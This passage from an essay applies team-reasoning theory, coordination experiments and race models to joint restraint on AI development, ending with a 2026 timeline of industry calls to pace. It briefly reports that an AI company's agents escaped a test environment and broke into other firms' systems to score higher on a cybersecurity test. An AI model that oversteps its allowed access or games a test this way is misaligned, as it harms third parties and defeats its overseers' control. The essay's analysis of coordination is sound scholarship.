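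If players who had done the group task chose the team's option more often than other players did, while expecting no more of their partners, best-reply theories could not easily explain the difference. If the task made no difference, that would be evidence against Bacharach's theory, provided the task had succeeded in making people think as a group. It would not count against Sugden's theory, because his team reasoners do not act until they have some assurance about the other player, and the experiment is deliberately designed without any. Testing his theory would require another condition in which both players do the group task and each knows that the other has done it.

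## How group size and doubt weaken joint choice

The experiments on team reasoning mostly pair two strangers, but an agreement to refrain from something may need twenty firms or a hundred states. Ann then has nineteen or ninety-nine others to doubt instead of one. If everyone's restraint is necessary, her own is useless when even one party goes ahead.

### The threshold for n parties

Bacharach's ω is the probability that a given person thinks "we". Gold and Sugden define it separately for each member, so it applies to a group of any size. The following extension of the two-person model uses invented payoffs for illustration and is not a published result.

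Suppose there are n parties. Those who think "we" restrain themselves and the rest go ahead. If all n restrain, each gains b compared with everyone going ahead. If even one goes ahead, nobody benefits, and each party that restrained in vain loses c. When Ann restrains, the probability that all the others do too is ω^(n−1). On average she therefore gets

bω^(n−1) − c(1 − ω^(n−1)).

This is above zero, and restraint is worth trying, when ω is greater than (c/(b + c))^(1/(n−1)). The table uses b = 25 and c = 5, so the gain from success is five times the loss from failure.

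| Parties | ω must be above | Chance that all the others restrain if ω is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.17 | 90% |
| **4** | 0.55 | 73% |
| **20** | 0.91 | 14% |
| **100** | 0.98 | 0.003% |

These payoffs are generous, since in every row Ann should restrain herself if she sees more than a one in six chance of success. Two parties can meet that condition even if each thinks the other will probably go ahead, but a hundred parties need to be almost certain of one another's restraint. Raising the stakes tenfold, from b = 25 to b = 250, lowers the threshold only from 0.91 to 0.81 for 20 parties, and from 0.98 to 0.96 for 100.

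In the two-person stag hunt, a team reasoner needed less confidence than an individual did, partly because the player who went ahead gained from the other's failed restraint. Here nobody gains from a failed attempt. The group's expected total is nω[(b + c)ω^(n−1) − c], which becomes positive at the same value of ω as Ann's own expected gain, so team reasoning does not reduce the confidence she needs. It only gives her grounds to expect that others who think "we" will restrain themselves when she does.

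The formula, like Bacharach's, also assumes that the parties' ways of thinking are independent, and its results depend heavily on that assumption. Suppose there is an even chance of a public disaster that would make each of 20 parties 99 percent likely to think "we", and that each is only 10 percent likely to do so otherwise. The average is about 0.55, far below the threshold, and 20 independent parties with that ω would have almost no chance of all restraining. But once the disaster has happened, the chance that the other 19 all restrain is 83 percent, and Ann should join them. Large groups therefore do better when something leads all their members to think "we" at once than when each member comes to it separately.

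### When some can stay out

Joint restraint may succeed without everyone taking part. If k of the n parties are enough, Ann's restraint succeeds when at least k − 1 of the others restrain. A plan for everyone to restrain is then better for her than a plan for nobody to restrain if, as before, the probability of success is above one in six.

| Share that must restrain | Threshold for 20 parties | Threshold for 100 parties |
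|---|---|---|
| **All** | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| **90%** | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| **75%** | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| **Half** | 0.34 | 0.44 |

In a very large group, the share that restrains will be close to ω, so the threshold approaches the required share. If three-quarters of the parties are enough, the threshold never rises above 0.75, however many parties there are. The number of AI companies or states that would have to hold back therefore matters a great deal.

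This margin for error can bring back the temptation to defect. Suppose it is enough for 18 of 20 parties to restrain themselves, and a party that goes ahead still shares in the benefit. Ann's restraint then makes a difference only if exactly 17 of the other 19 restrain themselves. The chance of that is 18 percent if each is 95 percent reliable, but little more than 1 percent if each is 99 percent reliable, so Ann has less reason, as an individual, to do her part when she can trust the others more.

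### Weakest-link experiments

Economists use weakest-link games, also called minimum-effort games, to study cases in which everyone's contribution is necessary. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known experiments. Each player picked a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. She earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest number picked in the group, minus $0.10 times her own number. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone picked 7 and $0.70 if everyone picked 1, but a player who picked 7 while someone else picked 1 earned only $0.10.

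A player does best by matching the lowest number the others pick, so each of the seven outcomes in which everyone picks the same number is a Nash equilibrium. The game is a stag hunt with seven levels of effort. If the only choices were 7 and 1, picking 7 would earn a player $0.60 more than picking 1 if everyone else also picked 7, and $0.60 less if anyone else picked 1. By the formula above, she would need to be more than 50 percent sure that a single partner would pick 7, but more than 95 percent sure of each of the others in a group of 15.

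Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* collects the results of several experiments with versions of this game. The table shows each group's lowest number in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest number was 7 | Lowest number was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| **3** | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| **6** | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| **8** | 5 | 0% | 100% |
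| **9** | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| **14–16** | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The seven largest groups, from van Huyck and colleagues' experiments, had all fallen to 1 after the third round. The players understood the game. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, reports that when the experimenters removed the cost of picking a high number, so that choosing 7 carried no risk, 84 percent of players chose it in the first round and 96 percent did by the fifth. When the cost came back, 84 percent went down to 1 within five rounds, even though the same people had just succeeded together.

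The pairs differed from the large groups in more than size. The pairs that did well kept the same partner throughout, so a player could pick 7 for a few rounds in the hope of drawing her partner up. When van Huyck and colleagues gave players a new partner each round, the players' choices showed no clear trend.

These results are weak evidence of whether people reason as a team, because a team reasoner who allows for the others' doubts may pick 1, as may someone reasoning individually, even though everyone picking 7 is plainly best for the group. But the results show that seeing the best joint plan is not enough to achieve it, even for eight people in a room. According to Weber, large groups have serious difficulty coordinating even when their members can talk.

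Crawford compared this game with one in which a player's payoff depends on the group's median choice, so a single low number does no harm. Groups of nine played it, and none collapsed. They settled on whatever the median had been in the first round, even in versions where matching on a higher number paid everyone more. This supports the idea that a margin for error protects a large group, but it also suggests that the margin won't move a group that starts too low to a higher number.

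Some large groups succeeded when they started small and grew. Weber started with two players and added others, usually one at a time, up to 12. In nine sessions the newcomers had seen the group's earlier results, and everyone knew it. Three of these nine groups were still at 7 when they reached full size, but four of the nine had fallen to 1 by their fourth round with all 12 players. Five groups that began with 12 players all fell to 1 at some point. Three groups whose newcomers had not seen the earlier results also fell to 1, by the time they had eight members. There were few groups, and the advantage of growth is statistically weak when each group counts as one observation. But it fits Sugden's view that people can get assurance from a record of cooperation, provided the newcomers know the record and the old members know that they do.

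Another remedy is to let players choose their partners. In the experiments reported in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (2011), this brought groups of every size to the best equilibrium, because players who made a high effort excluded those who didn't, and the excluded players learned to make more effort. No central authority punished anyone. But these players could succeed without the person they excluded. If a project needs every party, excluding one may hurt that party, but the project still needs its cooperation.

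How close members feel to one another also matters. Experiments by Starmer and his co-authors found that groups with a strong sense of "oneness" were very likely to reach the better equilibria. This seemed to be mainly because of what members believed about one another, rather than how much they cared about one another's payoffs. We would expect this result if closeness raises ω, but an individual reasoner would also pick a higher number if she expected the others to do so.

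### A hundred people in pairs

Noichl and Marx simulated 100 agents on a grid, each playing Hi-Lo, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours. The team reasoners did not know ω, so they tried different estimates and kept those that had recently produced high payoffs, usually over the last 12 rounds. Groups of neighbouring team reasoners formed, sustained one another's expectations, and survived when single members dropped out.

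The team reasoners succeeded in coordination games partly because, at first, only they could learn from experience. When Noichl and Marx let the individual reasoners learn too, the team reasoners' advantage vanished. The individual reasoners now chose like team reasoners in Hi-Lo and the stag hunt but still defected in the dilemma. Still, as long as some of the games were dilemmas, everyone's average payoff was higher when there were more team reasoners, even though an individual had nothing to gain by becoming one.

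Every game in the simulation has two players, so an agent that defects spoils only its own games. The simulation therefore does not test a joint choice by a hundred parties. Crawford's analysis of a simple stag hunt with two levels of effort shows how much this matters. When a large population plays in random pairs, high effort gives the higher payoff as long as more than half the players choose it, but when they all play one game together, it does so only if everybody chooses it. Noichl and Marx's results are thus a better guide to customs that spread through many separate dealings than to a treaty that fails if one state breaks it.

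### Equally good options and public plans

Larger groups also find it harder to settle on a plan. Bacharach's and Sugden's schemas require a single best profile, and Gold and Sugden leave open what team reasoners should do without one. If each party picks at random between two equally good options, two parties match half the time, but 20 parties all match only once in 524,288 attempts. Ties become more common too. If exactly 18 of 20 parties should restrain themselves and it doesn't matter which, 190 profiles are equally good.

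A plan that everyone can see solves this. It makes one profile stand out, and once the parties expect one another to look to the plan, following it is better than picking at random. Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, says that a group shares a plan if the members accept it and someone designed it, at least in part, so that they could do something together by following it. Accepting it means doing one's own part and letting the others do theirs. Members need not know the whole plan, as long as they can find out the parts that concern them.

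The planner doesn't need any power over the others. In one of Shapiro's examples, two men have to paint a house and nobody has told them how. They form a shared plan when one picks up a scraper, the other says he'll paint, and the first replies that he can't stand the fumes anyway.

A public plan works only if it is the only one, since two drafts with equal support would bring the tie back. Its details also affect how much the parties must trust one another. If the plan names just the 18 parties whose restraint is required, every one of them is needed, and with the payoffs used earlier ω has to be above 0.90. If it asks all 20 when 18 are enough, ω has to be above only 0.78. A cautious planner would ask for more restraint than the group needs and accept that some parties will notice the group could manage without theirs.

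### Gilbert on large groups

The existence of a plan does not show that anyone will follow it. Gilbert holds that members of a large population can bind themselves by openly expressing their readiness to be jointly committed. Gold and Sugden point out that this would remove the problem ω was meant to address. If people form a team by committing themselves, and they keep their commitments, the people who act as the team are the same people who make up the group they identify with.

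That proviso matters a great deal in a large group. Suppose every party has openly declared its readiness and each declaration is 95 percent reliable. With 20 parties, the chance that the other 19 all keep their word is 38 percent, which is enough to make restraint worth trying with b = 25 and c = 5. With 100 parties, the chance is 0.6 percent, which is far too low. Gilbert would say that a party that breaks its word wrongs all the others, and this may make declarations more reliable, but in a large group they would have to be very reliable for restraint to be worth trying.

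It is also unclear how so many people could express their readiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert has worried that requiring such expressions might limit how well her theory applies to political obligation, since most citizens have never clearly given one. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Shared Agency* add that she requires them only in basic cases. If people have already set up an authority together, it can commit them to further things without asking each of them again. This makes her view more plausible for a nation, but it relies on an authority. A hundred states are in some ways an easier case, because each can sign a document in front of the rest.

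### Shapiro on indifferent participants

Shapiro doubts that the members of a large group need to be committed to its goal. In his main example, Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do as he tells them. He has Baker scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie put on the new. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting, and Baker says he doesn't care, because he will get his money regardless. Shapiro thinks that if Charlie changes his mind and they finish, they have painted the house together, though neither ever intended that they paint it together. Many employees of a large company, like Baker, do their part for the pay and don't care whether the group reaches its goal.

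He also argues that Bratman's account breaks down as numbers grow. Bratman says that I can intend that "we" do something if your intention depends on mine and mine on yours. But suppose three friends plan a party and each is happy to go ahead with only one of the others. None of them is needed, so none can think that her intention settles whether there will be a party. Bratman could reply that a party given by two of them would be a different joint activity, but that doesn't help in a company whose employees have never heard of each other, since nobody's intention can depend on that of a person she doesn't know exists. The margin for error that makes joint restraint safer therefore also makes it harder for the parties to share an intention of Bratman's kind.

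Shapiro's alternative is a shared plan, usually with an authority to fill in the details and settle disputes. He imagines friends who sail to Nova Scotia. On an earlier trip they could not coordinate during storms, and they lost time because none of them minded whether they stopped in Maine, so this time they appoint a captain. Her authority comes from the crew's intention to adopt her orders as part of their own plans, and a sailor who ignores an order acts against that intention. In larger organisations, authority belongs to an office and continues when the person holding that office changes.

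This largely concedes that a large group needs an organising body. Shapiro thinks that many large joint activities are unlikely to succeed without some centralised control, and that indifferent participants will probably need detailed instructions and may need someone to check on them. But he does not say that every shared plan needs an authority, and his captain is not a central authority in the full sense, because she can decide for the crew but cannot force them to comply. A committee with no power to punish could do the same for parties that want to succeed and only need to know which plan to follow.

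It could not do what Abel does, which is to get Baker to scrape the paint by paying him. A party that would rather go ahead than restrain itself also needs a payment or a penalty, and a body that can provide these for every party is close to being a central authority. Shapiro accepts that someone who never accepted the plan may have no rational reason to obey it, and he requires only that most members accept it. Majority acceptance is enough for building a cathedral, where others can lay the missing bricks, but not for restraint that a single hold-out can ruin.

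The parties would also have to set up the organising body, which is itself a joint choice. Earlier public-goods experiments had found that small groups benefited from being able to form institutions that could impose sanctions or enforce commitments to cooperate. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) tested whether people would form such institutions in larger groups. When they increased the group size from four to eight or twelve, the institutions almost never formed. A large group may have a better chance if a few parties set up the body first and others join after seeing it work, as in Weber's more successful groups.

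## What kind of game restraint on AI is

People disagree about the payoffs of restraint on AI, and those payoffs determine how much team reasoning would have to contribute to bring restraint about. In a prisoner's dilemma, the parties need a reason to give up a private gain. In a stag hunt, they need assurance that the others will hold back too. If holding back is best for each party whatever the others do, they don't need to reason as a team. All three views have defenders, who mostly argue from models of two states or two firms.

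### The case that racing dominates

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the case for racing and then argue against it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as the best humans in every kind of thinking. The case rests on the assumptions that someone could build AGI soon, that whoever controlled it first could dominate everyone else, and that a rival is already racing or soon will be. States would then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do, and 0 if it holds back alone.

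*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes two people who think no treaty could hold. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that breaking out of an agreement would be too easy, and that a state that fell even months behind might never catch up. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is no guide to restraint on AI. A state can own nuclear weapons without firing them, and it can fire back if attacked. But if a rival secretly builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) and keeps control of it, other states are too late to build one in response.

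Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, extends the dilemma to many parties and thinks coordination on AI will be harder than it was on nuclear weapons, partly because military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart. But his framework counts a situation as a "tragedy" only if racing is the dominant strategy, so his conclusion depends on whether the payoffs make it dominant.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change two of those payoffs. They lower joint racing from 2 to 1 because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. They lower racing alone from 4 to 3 because rivals can steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres, so it may never dominate anyone. Racing alone is then worth no more than joint restraint, but a state that races still never does worse than one that holds back. To make their case, they must also claim that cooperation brings benefits of its own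 and that one state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

### What moves a party from one game to another

In the forum post's simple model, the chance of catastrophe determines what kind of game the two sides are playing. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side builds it, that side loses control of it with probability d, in which case both sides lose D. Otherwise the builder gains W and the other side loses W. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first.

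Building alone is then worth (1 − d)W − dD. This is negative, and worse than joint restraint, when d is above W/(W + D). That threshold is 10 percent if catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. If the rival builds, however, building is still the better reply, because the risk of catastrophe is the same either way and building gives a side an even chance of winning. Above the threshold, the game is therefore a stag hunt.

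The model also implies how much assurance each side needs. Holding back is the better choice when the probability that the rival will hold back is above (1 − d)W/(dD). The table gives this threshold under several assumptions.

| Chance of losing control | Catastrophe as bad as winning is good | 9 times as bad | 99 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2%** | racing dominates | racing dominates | 49% |
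| **5%** | racing dominates | racing dominates | 19% |
| **15%** | racing dominates | 63% | 6% |
| **30%** | racing dominates | 26% | 2% |
| **60%** | 67% | 7% | under 1% |

Aschenbrenner and Ash worry most about losing the race. According to the post, the switching point does not depend on how bad losing is, so this fear can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But it raises the assurance a party needs. If losing is twice as bad as winning is good, the 63 percent in the table becomes 72 percent.

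The ratio of D to W is harder to defend. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objected that the prize could be as large as the loss, because the winner could shape the whole future according to its own values, and a leader might hope to escape ageing and death. The first column describes a party that thinks this way, and there racing dominates unless catastrophe is more likely than not.

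Abraham and colleagues derive the same two games in a different way. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the country that develops it first and 2 to the other, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 percent. Before counting any added risk, accelerating alone raises that country's expected payoff by a quarter of the difference, or 2. If the added risk lowers both countries' payoffs by 1, whether one or both accelerate, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it lowers them by 4, they are in a stag hunt, and each should hold back if it is more than 50 percent sure that the other will.

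### The trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that restraint on AI is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. It accepts the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival, but argues that these make racing too dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival that was falling behind would have a reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished. A system able to overpower any army would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government. A state that cares about survival would therefore prefer that nobody build such a system, and would race only if it expected others to.

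The paper illustrates this with payoffs of 10 each for joint restraint, 1 each for joint racing, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it is more than 11 percent sure that its rival will. In another of the paper's examples, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90 percent sure that China would too. Both examples are trust dilemmas, so classifying a game as one gives little indication of whether two distrustful states could both hold back.

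The paper's remedy is verification. Inspections give each state evidence of what the other is doing, without changing the payoffs. Sugden's team reasoners wait for this kind of assurance before they cooperate.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition until scientists agree that development will be safe.

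In their model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that wins after pausing causes none. They measure the cost of catastrophe against the value of winning safely. If two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas give the following results:

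- Racing dominates if catastrophe costs less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, joint racing and joint pausing are both equilibria.
- Above 8.9 times, each state should pause whatever the other does.

A smaller prize lowers both thresholds. If the loser still gets 30 percent of what the winner gets, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty also lowers them, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would succeed.

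Pausing is never the best reply to a racer in the forum post's model or in that of Abraham and colleagues. It can be in this model because a state that "pauses" can still win. In the evenly matched example, the pausing state has an 18 percent chance of developing superintelligence first, and it would do so safely, so its pause lowers the risk of catastrophe for both sides from 15 to about 12 percent. A state that stopped development altogether would have no such chance, and racing would again be the best reply to a racer. The strongest of the three results therefore supports slow, careful development more than a ban.

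Unequal states can end up in a situation that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both paused, and catastrophe costs twice the value of a safe win. The leader should then pause whatever the laggard does. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing while the leader pauses, and it finds that gain worth the risk. Team reasoning by the leader would not change the outcome, because the leader already pauses out of self-interest and only the laggard needs a reason to give up a private gain.

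Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited. They think it is growing because opinion polls, expert statements and government summits show rising concern about losing control of AI. This evidence is indirect, since a government can set up a safety institute and still care more about the prize than the risk.

### Racing and pacing between two firms

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. The paper followed calls by AI executives in September 2026 to pace frontier AI development. Its model is more useful here than the one-off games because the firms can watch each other and change course.

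Two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any time, at a rate that rises with the firm's distance from the threshold. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β. Pacing means advancing at the same speed as the threshold, g.

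Fudenberg and Koh compare patterns of risk by calculating an effective risk, the constant rate of disaster at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual rising rate. Their main result uses two cutoffs. The figures in the table assume α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, with both firms starting at the threshold.

| Effective risk | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? | Better for both firms |
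|---|---|---|---|
| **Below (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5** | yes | no | racing |
| **Between 0.5 and 1** | yes | yes | pacing |
| **Above (1 − g)α = 1** | no | yes | pacing |

The cutoffs differ because each firm's progress reduces the other's profits. If both switch from pacing to racing, their profits grow faster by only 0.5. If one firm speeds up while its rival's course stays the same, its own profits grow faster by 1. When the risk is between these two figures, racing doesn't benefit the pair, but it is still each firm's best reply to a rival that always races.

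In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective risk is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If the leader races at once, it gets 0.3448 for each unit of its current profits. If it slows down until its rival catches up, it gets 0.3396 if the rival keeps racing and about 0.37 if the rival then paces. Slowing down is therefore worth trying if the leader thinks the rival is more than 17 percent likely to pace after catching up.

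This middle region is where team reasoning would make a difference, though Fudenberg and Koh do not discuss it. Both firms prefer pacing, and each will keep pacing out of self-interest if it expects the other to. But as in Hi-Lo, self-interest does not determine which equilibrium they should expect. Two firms that asked "what should we do?" would choose pacing, though the leader would still need some assurance before it gave up its lead.

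Below the lower cutoff, asking the same question would lead the firms to race. Both earn more by racing there, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. The model counts a disaster only as the end of the firms' profits, and a team of two firms that cared only about profits would impose the risk on everyone outside it. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they took some of the wider harm into account. The outcome of team reasoning about AI therefore depends heavily on who belongs to the "we".

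Faster safety research, higher risk and more patient firms all favour pacing. Faster safety research helps because the threshold rises more quickly, so firms that keep pace with it give up less growth. But if capabilities are already far above the threshold, safety takes so long to catch up that the leader prefers to keep racing, even in the pacing equilibrium.

### Hidden progress and doubts about the rival

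AI companies can use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. Pacing was already impossible at low effective risk. In the middle region it can now survive only if the lag is short enough, and at high risk it survives any lag. In the example above, with a constant risk of 0.9, pacing can survive only if the lag lets a secret racer raise its profits by no more than about 84 percent before its rival's response reaches the market.

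Firms could therefore benefit from letting each other see their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators who work within the companies, such as those from the research organisation METR. These evaluators would only have to ensure that a firm could not break away unnoticed for long, and would not need any power to punish.

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm suspects that its rival may be the type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Bacharach's team reasoners faced a similar doubt about whether the other player thinks as a "we". In both cases, the doubt can lead to a bad outcome even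 if it is mistaken.

### An AI race in an experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play the part of rival companies. They recruited participants through the online platform Prolific and analysed the choices of 338 of them, 44 percent from South Africa. In each round, both players in a pair chose Safe or Unsafe development and earned the following points:

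| | Rival: Safe | Rival: Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player: Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **Player: Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

A Safe choice moved a player forward one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two players split the prize if they were tied. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might lose everything. The chance rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

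Under these rules, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each at the lowest risk, 27 at the middle risk and 7 at the highest. Always choosing Safe was clearly better for the pair in the two higher-risk groups, but players often chose Unsafe in all three.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Safe more often at 90 percent risk than at 60 percent, and that a player's general attitude to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. In their fullest analyses, when a player was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next.

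Falling behind also made Unsafe choices more likely, but the evidence for this is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. That estimate was barely statistically significant, and not significant in a version of the analysis that left out the player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly negative.

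The players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm a developer's rivals, so the experiment can't show whether people hold back when they share the danger. Still, the copying suggests that a few careless developers could influence how the rest behave.

### How many must hold back, and whether they agree on the risk

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends only on the most advanced firm. If that is right, every developer able to pass the safety threshold has to hold back, while those far below it do not, at least for now. Roussel and colleagues think two players are a fair simplification today because so few countries have the computing power and talent, but they expect additional players to leave less room for a moratorium. More than two companies are already involved. Fudenberg and Koh name the heads of four American firms who have supported pacing,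 and adding one Chinese developer would make five.

If restraint needs everyone and the payoffs are the ones used earlier, each of five parties would have to be at least 64 percent likely to hold back, and each of ten at least 82 percent. A pause also gives others time to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that states can steal a leader's models and competitors can train their own systems on its outputs.

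Disagreement about the risk is another difficulty. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same dangers and rewards, and they say that cooperation depends on common knowledge of the dangers. In the forum post's model, team reasoners would not need to agree on exactly how large the risk is, because one side's win is the other's loss and joint restraint is therefore best for the pair if there is any risk. That no longer holds if AI brings benefits that both sides share.

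Suppose Ann and Ben run rival companies. The winner of the race would gain 10 and the loser would lose 2, but each would lose 90 in a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is below 4.3 percent, both do better on average if both race than if both hold back. Between 4.3 and 10 percent they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10 percent they are in a stag hunt. If Ann thinks the chance is 15 percent and Ben thinks it is 2 percent, they can both want what is best for the pair and still disagree about what that is. Neither Bacharach's schema nor Sugden's then applies, because each requires a best profile that both can recognise. They could agree to act on the average of their estimates, 8.5 percent. Joint restraint would then be best for the pair, but each would be tempted to race.

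Ann and Ben can both end up racing even if they privately agree about the risk. If both think the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent but each believes the other thinks it is 2 percent, each will expect the other to race, and will race too. Public statements could correct this mistake only if they were precise enough. According to the forum post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the chance at 10 percent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero", which is compatible with all three games.

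## Restraint by AI researchers and companies

Scientists have held back from promising research before without a central authority to stop them. In the early 1970s molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, creating what they called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues wrote to *Science* to ask scientists around the world to "join with the members of this committee in voluntarily deferring" two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell.

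As far as anyone knows, every laboratory that could have done these experiments complied. In Britain, the Medical Research Council told its own scientists to stop. The halt lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They replaced the halt with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments, and agreed to keep deferring the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines, which researchers it funded had to follow.

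Few laboratories had to agree, because Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their co-workers had published the basic technique only in November 1973. Cohen and Boyer both signed the letter. The signatories were giving up experiments of their own, and Berg had already shelved one in 1971 after a colleague objected to it. The signatories asked little of biologists, who had plenty of other experiments to do, and proposed an international meeting to decide what should come next. Cheating would also have brought little reward, because scientists earn credit by publishing, and publication would have exposed the cheating.

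The letter picked out a single profile of actions, and its signatories gave others some assurance by stopping first. It also comes close to the open expression of readiness that Gilbert describes, which invites others to answer. But the letter is weak evidence of team reasoning, because a biologist who cared only about her career would also have held back if she expected her colleagues to condemn her for continuing.

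The halt also doesn't show what happens when a lot of money is at stake. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. A year later, while several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco used a plasmid (a ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) that the NIH had not yet approved.

### From June to September 2026

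On June 4, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Axios describes Anthropic as the first leading AI company to do so explicitly. The company warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without meaningful human oversight, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, one of them Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

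A week later, on July 28, about 1,200 employees of rival AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that AI might soon advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and said that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

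The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that deliberate pacing would require. They did not promise to slow down or ask any company to. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that experts think the companies want a neutral, government-backed arrangement that can verify a slowdown and hold all of them to the same rules. Such an arrangement would be close to a central authority, at least over American companies. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause but did not want one yet.

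In August, Siegler (2026) thought in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the leading companies already seemed to be slowing together without a formal agreement, like racing drivers under a yellow flag. The lull ended in early September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no company had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of racing to self-improving superintelligence.

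In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei proposed a slowdown in three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same ongoing access that its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

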